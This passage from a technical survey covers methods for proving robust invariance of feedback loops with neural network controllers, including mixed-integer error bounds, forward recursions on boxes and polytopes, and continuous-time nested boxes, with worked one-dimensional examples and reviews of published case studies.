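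In the saturating example, the baseline κ(x) = −x gives the closed loop 0.5x everywhere. The network clips x to [−1, 1], so its largest error on [−r, r] with r ≥ 1 is r − 1. Adding the original disturbance of 0.1 makes the total disturbance at most r − 0.9. The interval is RPI for the baseline loop if 0.5r + r − 0.9 ≤ r, or r ≤ 1.8. Both replacements therefore recover M in this example.

As with secant slopes, the result depends on the domain. On [−3, 3], the error reaches 2 and the total disturbance reaches 2.1. The linear formula for the minimal set then gives a set of half-width 4.2, which does not fit inside X.

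For a trained network, a mixed-integer linear program can find the largest error exactly. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) does this with model predictive control as the baseline. The program uses a binary variable for each neuron, as in a hybrid zonotope. Because the predictive controller's command is the solution of an optimisation problem, the program also uses a binary variable for each constraint of that problem, to indicate whether it holds with equality. The solver then maximises the error over all states without listing the affine regions.

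They prove that if the largest error is below a certain threshold, then a sublevel set of the predictive controller's cost function is RPI, and the state converges to a smaller set around the origin. They tested this on six arrangements of masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight states and up to three commands. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons. The largest error was below the threshold in all six cases, and computing it took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop. In four cases, they tried to compute an explicit list of the predictive controller's own regions but stopped after more than an hour.

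These examples have more states than the neural loops in any exact recursion described so far. But the plants had no external disturbance, and the six results are not strictly proven because Fabiani and Goulart used numerical estimates for some of the constants that determine the threshold.

Clipping the network's command to the actuator's limits never increases the error, because the baseline command already lies within them.

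A later paper, Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, combines network error with uncertain plant matrices. Let S be a convex polytope around the origin, and suppose the baseline sends every scaled copy bS with b ≤ 1 into λbS for some λ < 1, whichever plant matrices occur. Suppose also that the effect of the error always lies in μS. The next state from bS then lies in (λb + μ)S, so bS is RPI if

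μ/(1 − λ) ≤ b ≤ 1.

External disturbances fit into the same argument. If W lies in νS, then μ + ν replaces μ.

### A power converter

The thresholds above come from analysing a baseline that was not designed to tolerate errors. An engineer can instead choose the tolerance first and then train the network to meet it. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) does this for a DC–DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. Its two states are a current and a voltage, and the command is the fraction of time a switch is on.

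The baseline was a tube-based predictive controller designed to tolerate errors of up to 0.1 in the command. It steered a disturbance-free model of the converter, and a linear gain K kept the real state close to the model's state. The network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and was trained on 5,000 samples of the baseline. The largest error, computed with a mixed-integer program, was 0.073, within the tolerance.

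The network loop therefore satisfies its constraints from every state where the baseline has a solution, and its state converges to the minimal RPI set of the linear loop with gain K and command disturbances of up to 0.1. The baseline applies only the linear gain on this set, so the set is also RPI for the network loop. The network loop may have a smaller RPI set, because the network's error is always below 0.1.

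The error takes up 0.073 of the tolerance, leaving only 0.027 for real disturbances of the command. To make the state converge to the operating point itself, Schwan and colleagues propose switching from the network to the linear gain once the state enters the minimal set.

They also ran a network on a prototype converter, where each command took at most 27.5 microseconds to compute. But this network imitated a different predictive controller, which they had not designed for robustness. The network's largest error was 0.24, and they verified its stability by solving a separate, harder optimisation problem.

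The binary variables make all these programs slow to solve for large networks. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) addresses this by first computing narrower ranges for each neuron's weighted sum. To discard cases early, a solver repeatedly solves simplified problems in which the binary variables can take any value between 0 and 1, and narrower ranges make these problems more accurate. The simplest way to compute the ranges is to pass intervals from layer to layer, but the intervals become exponentially looser with depth. Solving an optimisation problem for each neuron gives the tightest ranges but takes the longest. Optimising over one layer at a time is a compromise, and its computation grows linearly with depth.

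### Error bounds that depend on the state

A single bound on the error allows the worst error to occur anywhere, including at the equilibrium. It can therefore guarantee convergence only to a set around the equilibrium, even without external disturbances. If e(0) = 0 and the error changes by at most L times the distance between two states, then |e(x)| ≤ L|x|, which vanishes at the origin.

With such a bound, the error acts like an uncertain change in the matrix. For a linear baseline u = Kx, the loop becomes

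x+ = (A + BK + BΔ)x + w,

where Δ is an unknown matrix of norm at most L. This is a linear difference inclusion.

In the saturating example, the uniform error bound on the interval [−1.7, 1.7] is 0.7, so the total disturbance is at most 0.8, and linear theory guarantees convergence to [−1.6, 1.6]. The proportional bound has L = 0.7/1.7 ≈ 0.412. Adding L to the baseline slope of 0.5 gives 0.912, the largest secant slope on this interval, which guarantees convergence to [−1.133, 1.133]. Recomputing L on this smaller interval tightens the guarantee to [−0.262, 0.262]. The error is zero there, so the next step gives the true minimal set, [−0.2, 0.2].

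The shrinking construction of Ghaemi and colleagues bounds the error separately at each state. With an error limit of max(0, |x| − 1) at state x, the half-widths in the example are 1.6, 1.5, 1.35, 1.125, 0.788 and so on, and they approach 0.2.

Trained networks often fail a test based on L. To prove exponential convergence to the origin, Fabiani and Goulart needed L to be small near it, and only four of their six examples passed. Schwan and colleagues tried the same test on a double integrator, a plant with a position and a velocity. The test required L below 0.0436, but the measured values were generally orders of magnitude larger, and no network passed. Training fits a network to the baseline's commands at sample points, which does not force the slopes of the two controllers to match between those points.

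### What each replacement gives up

A family of matrices needs no baseline controller, but every matrix in it acts around one chosen centre, which must be a stable equilibrium. The two-attractor loop x+ = 0.5x + clip(x, −1, 1) + w has secant slope 1.5 near zero, so an inclusion centred at zero has no bounded nonempty RPI set, although the loop has several. Treating the network as an error works better in this case. The plant is stable without control, so the baseline can be u = 0 and the error is the network's whole command. As computed earlier, this gives the attracting set [−2.2, 2.2] exactly.

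If the plant is unstable, the baseline controller has to stabilise it, and a network trained by trial and error may not come with such a controller. A linear gain can serve as the baseline, but the network may differ from it too much for the test to succeed.

Convexity limits both replacements when the baseline is linear. In the loop x+ = 3.9 − 2 min(|x|, 1) + w with X = [−3, 3], M consists of [−3, −0.5] and [0.5, 3]. A convex RPI subset of X must lie in one of these intervals, so it misses at least half of M.

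An exact backward step can recover the missing half. The loop has an equilibrium at 1.9, and the secant slopes from this point lie between −0.714 and 0 on [0.5, 3]. With these slope bounds, [0.5, 3] is RPI for the inclusion. Starting the exact recursion from this interval gives all of M in one step, because every state in [−3, −0.5] moves into [0.5, 3].

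## Recursions on boxes and polytopes

Another way to avoid long lists of polytopes is to keep the network exact and simplify the sets. Each iterate is a single box, or a polytope whose face directions the user fixes in advance, so the method only has to compute how far out each face lies. It does this with mixed-integer linear programming, without listing the network's affine regions. It also needs no stable baseline controller, unlike the error bounds of Schwan and colleagues.

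### The furthest next state in one direction

Take a polytope S of current states and a direction y. The support function h(f(S) + W, y) is the largest value of y·x+ over all x in S and all w in W. If the plant is linear, only the neurons make this problem hard. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum a ranges from α < 0 to β > 0 on S. With a binary variable t, four inequalities describe its output z exactly:

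z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a − αt, z ≤ β(1 − t).

The constraints give z = a when t = 0, which requires a ≥ 0, and z = 0 when t = 1, which requires a ≤ 0. A solver that maximises y·x+ under these constraints therefore finds the exact support function.

Karg and Lucia introduced this computation for linear plants with ReLU controllers. They took the encoding from earlier work on networks alone, added the plant's equations, and included one copy of the network for each time step.

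In the saturating example, let S = [−3, 3] and y = 1. With both neurons on, the next state is at most 1.5 · 3 − 1 + 0.1 = 3.6. With only ReLU(x + 1) on, it is at most 0.6, and with both off, at most −0.4. The largest of these bounds is 3.6, so by symmetry the set of all next states is [−3.6, 3.6].

When a solver lets t take any value between 0 and 1, it gets an upper bound on the maximum, and tighter values of α and β make this bound tighter. Karg and Lucia use one large constant in place of −α and β for every neuron. If this constant is 10, the upper bound in the example is 7.6. With each neuron's own limits, it is 3.6, which is already the exact maximum. Sosnin and Tsay tighten these limits using both the standard encoding and newer, stronger ones.

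*Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2024) extends the program to maxout networks and piecewise affine plants. A maxout neuron outputs the largest of its weighted sums. The program assigns a binary variable to each sum and requires exactly one of them to equal 1. The output must be at least as large as every sum and no larger than the selected one, so the selected sum is the largest. Each piece of the plant also has a binary variable, and the piece's inequalities and affine map apply only when that variable equals 1.

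### Fixing the face directions

Let c_1, …, c_l be the chosen face directions. The outer image of a set S is the polytope

Out(S) = {x : c_i·x ≤ h(f(S) + W, c_i) for every i}.

The polytope computed from a set S contains every possible next state from S and touches the set of next states in each chosen direction. Computing it requires solving one mixed-integer program per direction. For boxes, the directions are the positive and negative coordinate axes.

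The outer image is monotone, meaning that S ⊆ T implies Out(S) ⊆ Out(T), because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. If Out(S) ⊆ S, then S is RPI. The converse also holds if S is a polytope whose face directions are all among the c_i. The program therefore determines exactly whether such a set is RPI, even though Out(S) may be larger than the true image.

With poorly chosen directions, the method can fail to find a bounded RPI set even when the loop is a contraction. The earlier linear loop, which rotates the plane by 45 degrees and divides lengths by √2, with each disturbance component at most 0.1 in magnitude, is an example. A box with half-widths a and b has an outer image with half-width (a + b)/2 + 0.1 in both coordinates. This is larger than the smaller of a and b, so no bounded box is RPI.

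Adding the four diagonal directions solves the problem, because the rotation maps each of the eight directions to another of the eight. The outer image of an octagon with these directions therefore equals its true image. Repeated outer images then converge to this loop's minimal RPI set, which is also an octagon with these directions.

### A forward recursion for a large invariant set

To find a large RPI set inside X, Teichrib and Schulze Darup repeatedly replace the current polytope by the part of its outer image that lies in X:

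P_0 = X, P_{k+1} = Out(P_k) ∩ X.

They stop when Out(P_k) ⊆ P_k, which proves that P_k is RPI. By monotonicity, the sets never grow.

They avoid the exact backward recursion because it needs all the affine pieces of the network, which they call intractable to find even for small networks. That claim is too pessimistic for loops with two states, since Vincent and Schwager listed more than 90,000 regions for their aircraft. The mixed-integer method is more useful when listing the regions takes too long.

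The update looks like the backward recursion but removes different states. A backward step removes the states from which the loop can leave the current set. The forward update removes the states outside the outer image, which the loop cannot reach from the current set in one step. It can therefore keep an unsafe state and discard a safe one:

| Loop, with \|w\| ≤ 0.1 | X | Result of the forward recursion | Maximal RPI set |
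|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating example | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] at once | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Saturating example | [−3, 3] | stays at [−3, 3] for ever | [−1.8, 1.8] |
| x+ = 0.25 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x) + w | [−1, 3] | [−1, 0.35] after one update | [−1, 1.8] |
| x+ = 0.5x + clip(x, −1, 1) + w | [−1, 3] | approaches [−1, 2.2], never stops | [0.2, 3] |

In the third row, the states between 0.35 and 1.8 are safe, but the loop never reaches them from X, so the first update removes them. One backward step from [−1, 0.35] recovers them all. In the last row, the iterates exclude the safe states above 2.2 and include the unsafe states below 0.2.

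### When the forward recursion stops

The saturating example with X = [−3, 3] shows how the forward recursion can get stuck. The outer image of X is [−3.6, 3.6], and intersecting it with X gives X again. The stopping test fails because 3.6 is greater than 3, and every later update repeats the same computation.

Teichrib and Schulze Darup give a sufficient condition for the recursion to stop. Let Outᵏ(X) be the result of applying the outer image k times without intersecting with X in between. In 2024 they required some k with

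Outᵏ⁺¹(X) ⊆ Outᵏ(X) ⊆ X.

In their 2025 extension to disturbances, Teichrib and Schulze Darup require only that Outᵏ⁺¹(X) ⊆ X. By monotonicity, P_k ⊆ Outᵏ(X), so Out(P_k) ⊆ Outᵏ⁺¹(X) ⊆ X. Intersecting Out(P_k) with X therefore leaves it unchanged, so Out(P_k) = P_{k+1} ⊆ P_k and the stopping test passes.

In the saturating example, the half-widths of Outᵏ(X) grow without limit (3, 3.6, 4.5, 5.85, …), so both conditions fail for every k. The backward recursion does not stop either, but its iterates approach [−1.8, 1.8], while the forward recursion makes no progress.

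The 2025 condition also guarantees that the exact backward recursion stops. If Outᵏ⁺¹(X) ⊆ X, every trajectory that starts in X is in X at time k + 1, even if it left X before then. As shown earlier for Y_{k+1}, this implies that the backward recursion reaches the maximal RPI set M in at most k steps. So whenever the condition guarantees that the forward recursion gives an answer, the backward recursion would find all of M, if it were computationally feasible.

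The reverse is not true. For the rotating loop with X = [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the backward recursion stops after one step, but the forward recursion with boxes stays at X forever. With the eight directions, the forward recursion stops after one update and gives an octagon with about 69% of the area of M.

When the recursion is stuck, the user can test smaller sets directly. For intervals [−r, r] in the saturating example, ten bisection tests between r = 1, which passes, and r = 3, which fails, locate the largest valid r to within about 0.002. In other loops, a larger copy of a set may pass although a smaller one fails, so bisection may miss the largest valid copy, but every set that passes is RPI.

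### Repeated images for a small invariant set

The second algorithm of Teichrib and Schulze Darup starts from the large RPI set P found by the first and takes outer images repeatedly:

Q_0 = P, Q_{k+1} = Out(Q_k).

Since Q_1 ⊆ Q_0, monotonicity gives Q_{k+1} ⊆ Q_k for every k. Every Q_k is therefore RPI, and every trajectory that starts in P is in Q_k from step k on. The user can stop the recursion after any step and still have a valid set.

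One could instead enclose the exact set of states reachable after k steps, using a single program with k copies of the network. This may give a smaller set, but the enclosure might not be invariant. The program also has k times as many binary variables, and in the worst case its solution time grows exponentially with k. Computing one-step images repeatedly means solving more programs, but their size stays the same.

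To decide when to stop, Teichrib and Schulze Darup choose a tolerance ε > 0 and shrink the current set to G = Q_k/(1 + ε). They stop when G ⊆ Out(G). If this test passes, then

Q_∞ ⊆ Q_k ⊆ (1 + ε)Q_∞,

where Q_∞ is the limit of the sets Q_k.

The left inclusion holds because the sets shrink. For the right one, applying Out repeatedly to both sides of G ⊆ Out(G) shows that each image of G contains the previous one, and therefore contains G. Since Q_k is convex and contains the origin, G lies in Q_k, so the j-th image of G lies in Q_{k+j}. Therefore G lies in every later set and in the limit, and multiplying by 1 + ε gives the right inclusion.

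In the loop x+ = 0.5x + clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and X = [−3, 3], all of X is RPI. The half-widths at successive steps are 3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.3 and so on, approaching 2.2. With ε = 0.001, the test passes at step 9, where the half-width is about 2.2016.

### What the tolerance measures

The tolerance applies to the distance from Q_k to the limit of the computed sets, not to a minimal RPI set. In the loop just described, the limit is [−2.2, 2.2], which is eleven times as wide as either minimal RPI set, [1.8, 2.2] or [−2.2, −1.8]. This is partly because the recursion starts from a large set, whose images include the states of every trajectory that starts in it, even those that take a long time to settle. Here the limit is the smallest closed RPI set that every trajectory approaches, so it describes where the state will end up.

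Even this can fail at the edge of the safe region. In the saturating example, if the recursion starts from M = [−1.8, 1.8], the worst disturbance at 1.8 leads back to 1.8, so every image equals M and the recursion never gets closer to the true minimal set [−0.2, 0.2]. The test with ε = 0.001 also fails at every step, since a slightly smaller interval has a still smaller image. The program should therefore also stop when Q_{k+1} = Q_k. If the recursion starts from [−1.79, 1.79] instead, the half-widths approach 0.2.

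The face directions are a second cause of error. A box that encloses the image adds states that the loop cannot reach, and the next image includes their successors. Adding face directions can reduce this error but not the error from the starting set.

Teichrib and Schulze Darup start from P. They also consider starting from the origin, as for linear loops, but decide against it because the trajectories from P in a piecewise affine loop might never reach the resulting set.

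### An experiment without disturbances

The 2024 experiment used a plant with two state variables and a different linear map in each quadrant of the plane. The constraint set was X = [−10, 10] × [−10, 10], and the command had to stay between −1 and 1. Teichrib and Schulze Darup solved a predictive control problem for 1,000 random states and trained a maxout network with three layers of three neurons on the states for which the problem was feasible.

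With boxes, the first algorithm stopped after one iteration. The large set was [−7.15, 8.76] × [−10, 8.37], about 73% of the area of X. The stopping condition held at k = 5, so the algorithm finished earlier than guaranteed.

One simulated trajectory that started outside the large set left X at the first step. Another also started outside but stayed in X and reached the small set. The first algorithm therefore missed some safe states, as it did in the one-dimensional examples.

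With a tolerance of ε = 0.001 (0.1%), the second algorithm took 81 steps to find the small set, [−0.25, 0.32] × [−0.33, 0.27]. Since the plant has no disturbance and the origin is an equilibrium, the origin alone is an invariant set. The minimal set is therefore a single point, but the computed box is more than half a unit wide. The result does not show whether the loop keeps moving inside the box or the boxes just enclose the images too loosely.

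Teichrib and Schulze Darup then changed the controller to make the origin asymptotically stable. They designed a piecewise affine controller that stabilises the plant inside an ellipse, which they made as small as possible while still covering the small set. The network steers the state into the ellipse in at most 81 steps, where the second controller takes over. The combined controller brings every trajectory starting in the large set to the origin, but the proof no longer applies to the network alone.

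### Adding disturbances and nonlinear plants

In 2025, Teichrib and Schulze Darup added the disturbance w to the mixed-integer program as a continuous variable limited by linear inequalities, so disturbances need no extra binary variables. The limits may differ between the pieces of the plant, in which case the inequalities for a piece apply only when its binary variable equals 1. The disturbance set can then be smaller near the operating point, for example, where the model is more accurate.

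Both constructions also work with boxes and polytopes. The forward recursion P_{k+1} = Out(P_k) ∩ X gives a large RPI set when it stops, and repeated outer images of that set give smaller ones. The proofs require only that the outer image is monotone and contains the true image. Any faster enclosure with these two properties, such as one that relaxes the binary variables, also works, though the sets may be worse.

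The trajectories from the large set all enter Q_k, but this does not yet prove that Q_k is stable. Stability also requires that trajectories which start just outside Q_k stay close to it. Teichrib and Schulze Darup prove this if some factor a > 1 satisfies

aQ_k ⊆ Q_{k−1}.

States just outside Q_k then lie in aQ_k, and therefore in Q_{k−1}, so they enter Q_k at the next step. In the saturating example, the images of the interval [−1.8, 1.8] do not shrink, so the condition fails. This interval is indeed not stable, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 drives every state above 1.8 further and further away.

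A nonlinear plant can be replaced by a piecewise affine approximation, with the approximation error treated as the disturbance. The error bound must hold for every state in X and every admissible command. Both sets are then also invariant for the real loop, and every trajectory that starts in the large set enters the small set after finitely many steps and stays there.

### Two experiments with disturbances

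The first case study reused the four-quadrant plant, with disturbances of up to 0.15 in each coordinate. The first algorithm again used boxes and stopped after one iteration, returning the large set [−7.3, 8.91] × [−10, 8.52].

This set is larger than the one without disturbances. Three of its sides lie exactly 0.15 further out, and the fourth is on the boundary of X in both cases. The maximal RPI set cannot grow when the disturbances do, but the forward recursion computes images, and adding W makes an image larger. The exact difference of 0.15 suggests that both experiments used the same network. In that case, the larger box is also invariant without disturbances, so the 2024 algorithm did not even find the largest invariant box.

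For the small set, Teichrib and Schulze Darup used eight face directions, 45 degrees apart. The test with ε = 0.001 passed after 51 steps. Each program had 31 binary variables, 27 for the network and four for the plant. A single program for all 51 steps would have had 1,581.

The stability condition held with a = 1 + 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the stability proof covers only an extremely thin layer around the small set. The proof that trajectories from the large set reach the small set within 51 steps does not depend on the factor a.

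They also simulated 100 trajectories with random disturbances from each of two starting points, and all reached the small set. From one starting point, the disturbance pushed some trajectories into a different quadrant from the undisturbed trajectory. A different linear map then applied, and these trajectories moved far from the undisturbed one before reaching the small set. An analysis that adds a fixed margin around the undisturbed trajectory could miss this behaviour, whereas the outer images include it.

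The second case study was a nonlinear double integrator,

x₁+ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5u + 0.025(x₁² + x₂²),
x₂+ = x₂ + u + 0.025(x₁² + x₂²),

with both states between −6 and 6 and the command between −2 and 2. Its piecewise affine approximation divided the state space into nine squares with sides of length 4. The largest error in either coordinate was 0.1186, and they used this bound in all nine squares. The controller was a maxout network with five layers of five neurons, trained on the feasible states from a grid of 900.

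With eight directions, the first algorithm needed 19 iterations, and the second needed 20 steps with ε = 0.001. Each program had 134 binary variables, only nine from the plant. Halving the sides of the squares would reduce the error bound to about a quarter, because the nonlinear term is quadratic. It would require 36 squares and add 27 binary variables to each program.

Both studies show that the method can handle disturbances and model error. Because the plant had only two states in each, they do not show how the method's running time grows with the number of states.

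### Nested boxes in continuous time

In continuous time, the state cannot leave a box without crossing one of its faces, so it is enough to check the velocity on the faces, whereas a discrete-time test needs the image of the whole set. In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) use this to certify boxes for nonlinear plants with disturbances. They bound the velocity component along the axis perpendicular to each face, from below on lower faces and from above on upper faces. If all the lower bounds are at least zero and all the upper bounds are at most zero, no trajectory can leave the box.

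This condition is also necessary when the bounds are as tight as possible. A mixed-integer linear program gives these tightest bounds for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. For larger networks and nonlinear plants, Harapanahalli and colleagues use bounds that are faster to compute but may be looser.

The bounds must account for how the controller counteracts the plant. In the saturating example on [−1, 1], the term 1.5x lies in [−1.5, 1.5] and the command lies in [−1, 1]. Adding these ranges gives [−2.5, 2.5], although the two terms always sum to 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid this overestimate by enclosing the network between two linear functions with the same slope. They add this slope to the plant's slope before computing any ranges, so the bounds reflect the controller's stabilising effect.

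One invariant box then gives a family of invariant boxes. If each face of the box moves at its computed velocity bound, the lower faces can only move up and the upper faces down, so the box shrinks. If the bounds are monotone, every box produced this way is invariant, and the boxes converge to a limit that attracts all trajectories from the first box. Running the motion backwards in time enlarges the box, and the larger boxes are invariant for as long as the condition holds.

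A continuous-time version of the saturating example shows both directions. Let the velocity be 0.5x + u + w, with the same network and |w| ≤ 0.1, and start with the interval [−1, 1]. After time τ, the shrinking interval has half-width

0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.5τ),

and the interval obtained by going back by τ has half-width

1.8 − 0.8e^(−0.5τ).

The family contains every interval [−r, r] with r strictly between 0.2 and 1.8, so a single starting interval leads as close as desired to both the minimal set and the maximal one. In discrete time, repeated images approach the minimal set, and a separate, growing backward recursion approaches the maximal one.

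Boxes aligned with the coordinate axes often fit a loop poorly, so Harapanahalli and colleagues also apply the method after a linear change of coordinates. A box in the new coordinates is a parallelotope, or slanted box, in the old ones. They choose the new coordinates from a linear approximation of the loop around its equilibrium.

Their example had eight states, the positions and velocities of two vehicles in the plane. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steered the leader, and a conventional controller made the second vehicle follow it. Disturbances could change each acceleration by up to 0.005. Verifying the first invariant set took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 sets took about 40 seconds.

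In the leader's position, the first set extended at most 0.06 from the equilibrium, while the four obstacles that the network had learned to avoid were centred at (±4, ±4). The computation proved that the vehicles stay near their destination, but the first set does not show whether the leader avoids the obstacles on the way there.

Harapanahalli and Coogan later used a similar condition to train a controller together with an invariant polytope. This method scales to more than 50 states, far more than any other computation described here, partly because training can adjust the controller until the condition holds, which is not possible when verifying an existing network.

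### Bounds on a different maximal set

In their August 2026 paper on neural network control systems, Ye, Zhang and Xu compute inner and outer approximations of the maximal controlled invariant set. This differs from the maximal RPI set of a loop with a fixed controller, because their network models the plant and the command is still free.

If a fixed network controller with admissible commands runs the same plant, the closed loop's maximal RPI set lies inside the outer bound. The inner bound gives no guarantee for a particular controller. For example, if a network that always outputs zero controls the plant from the saturating example, disturbances can drive the state out of X from any starting point. The maximal RPI set is then empty, although the maximal controlled invariant set is [−1.8, 1.8].
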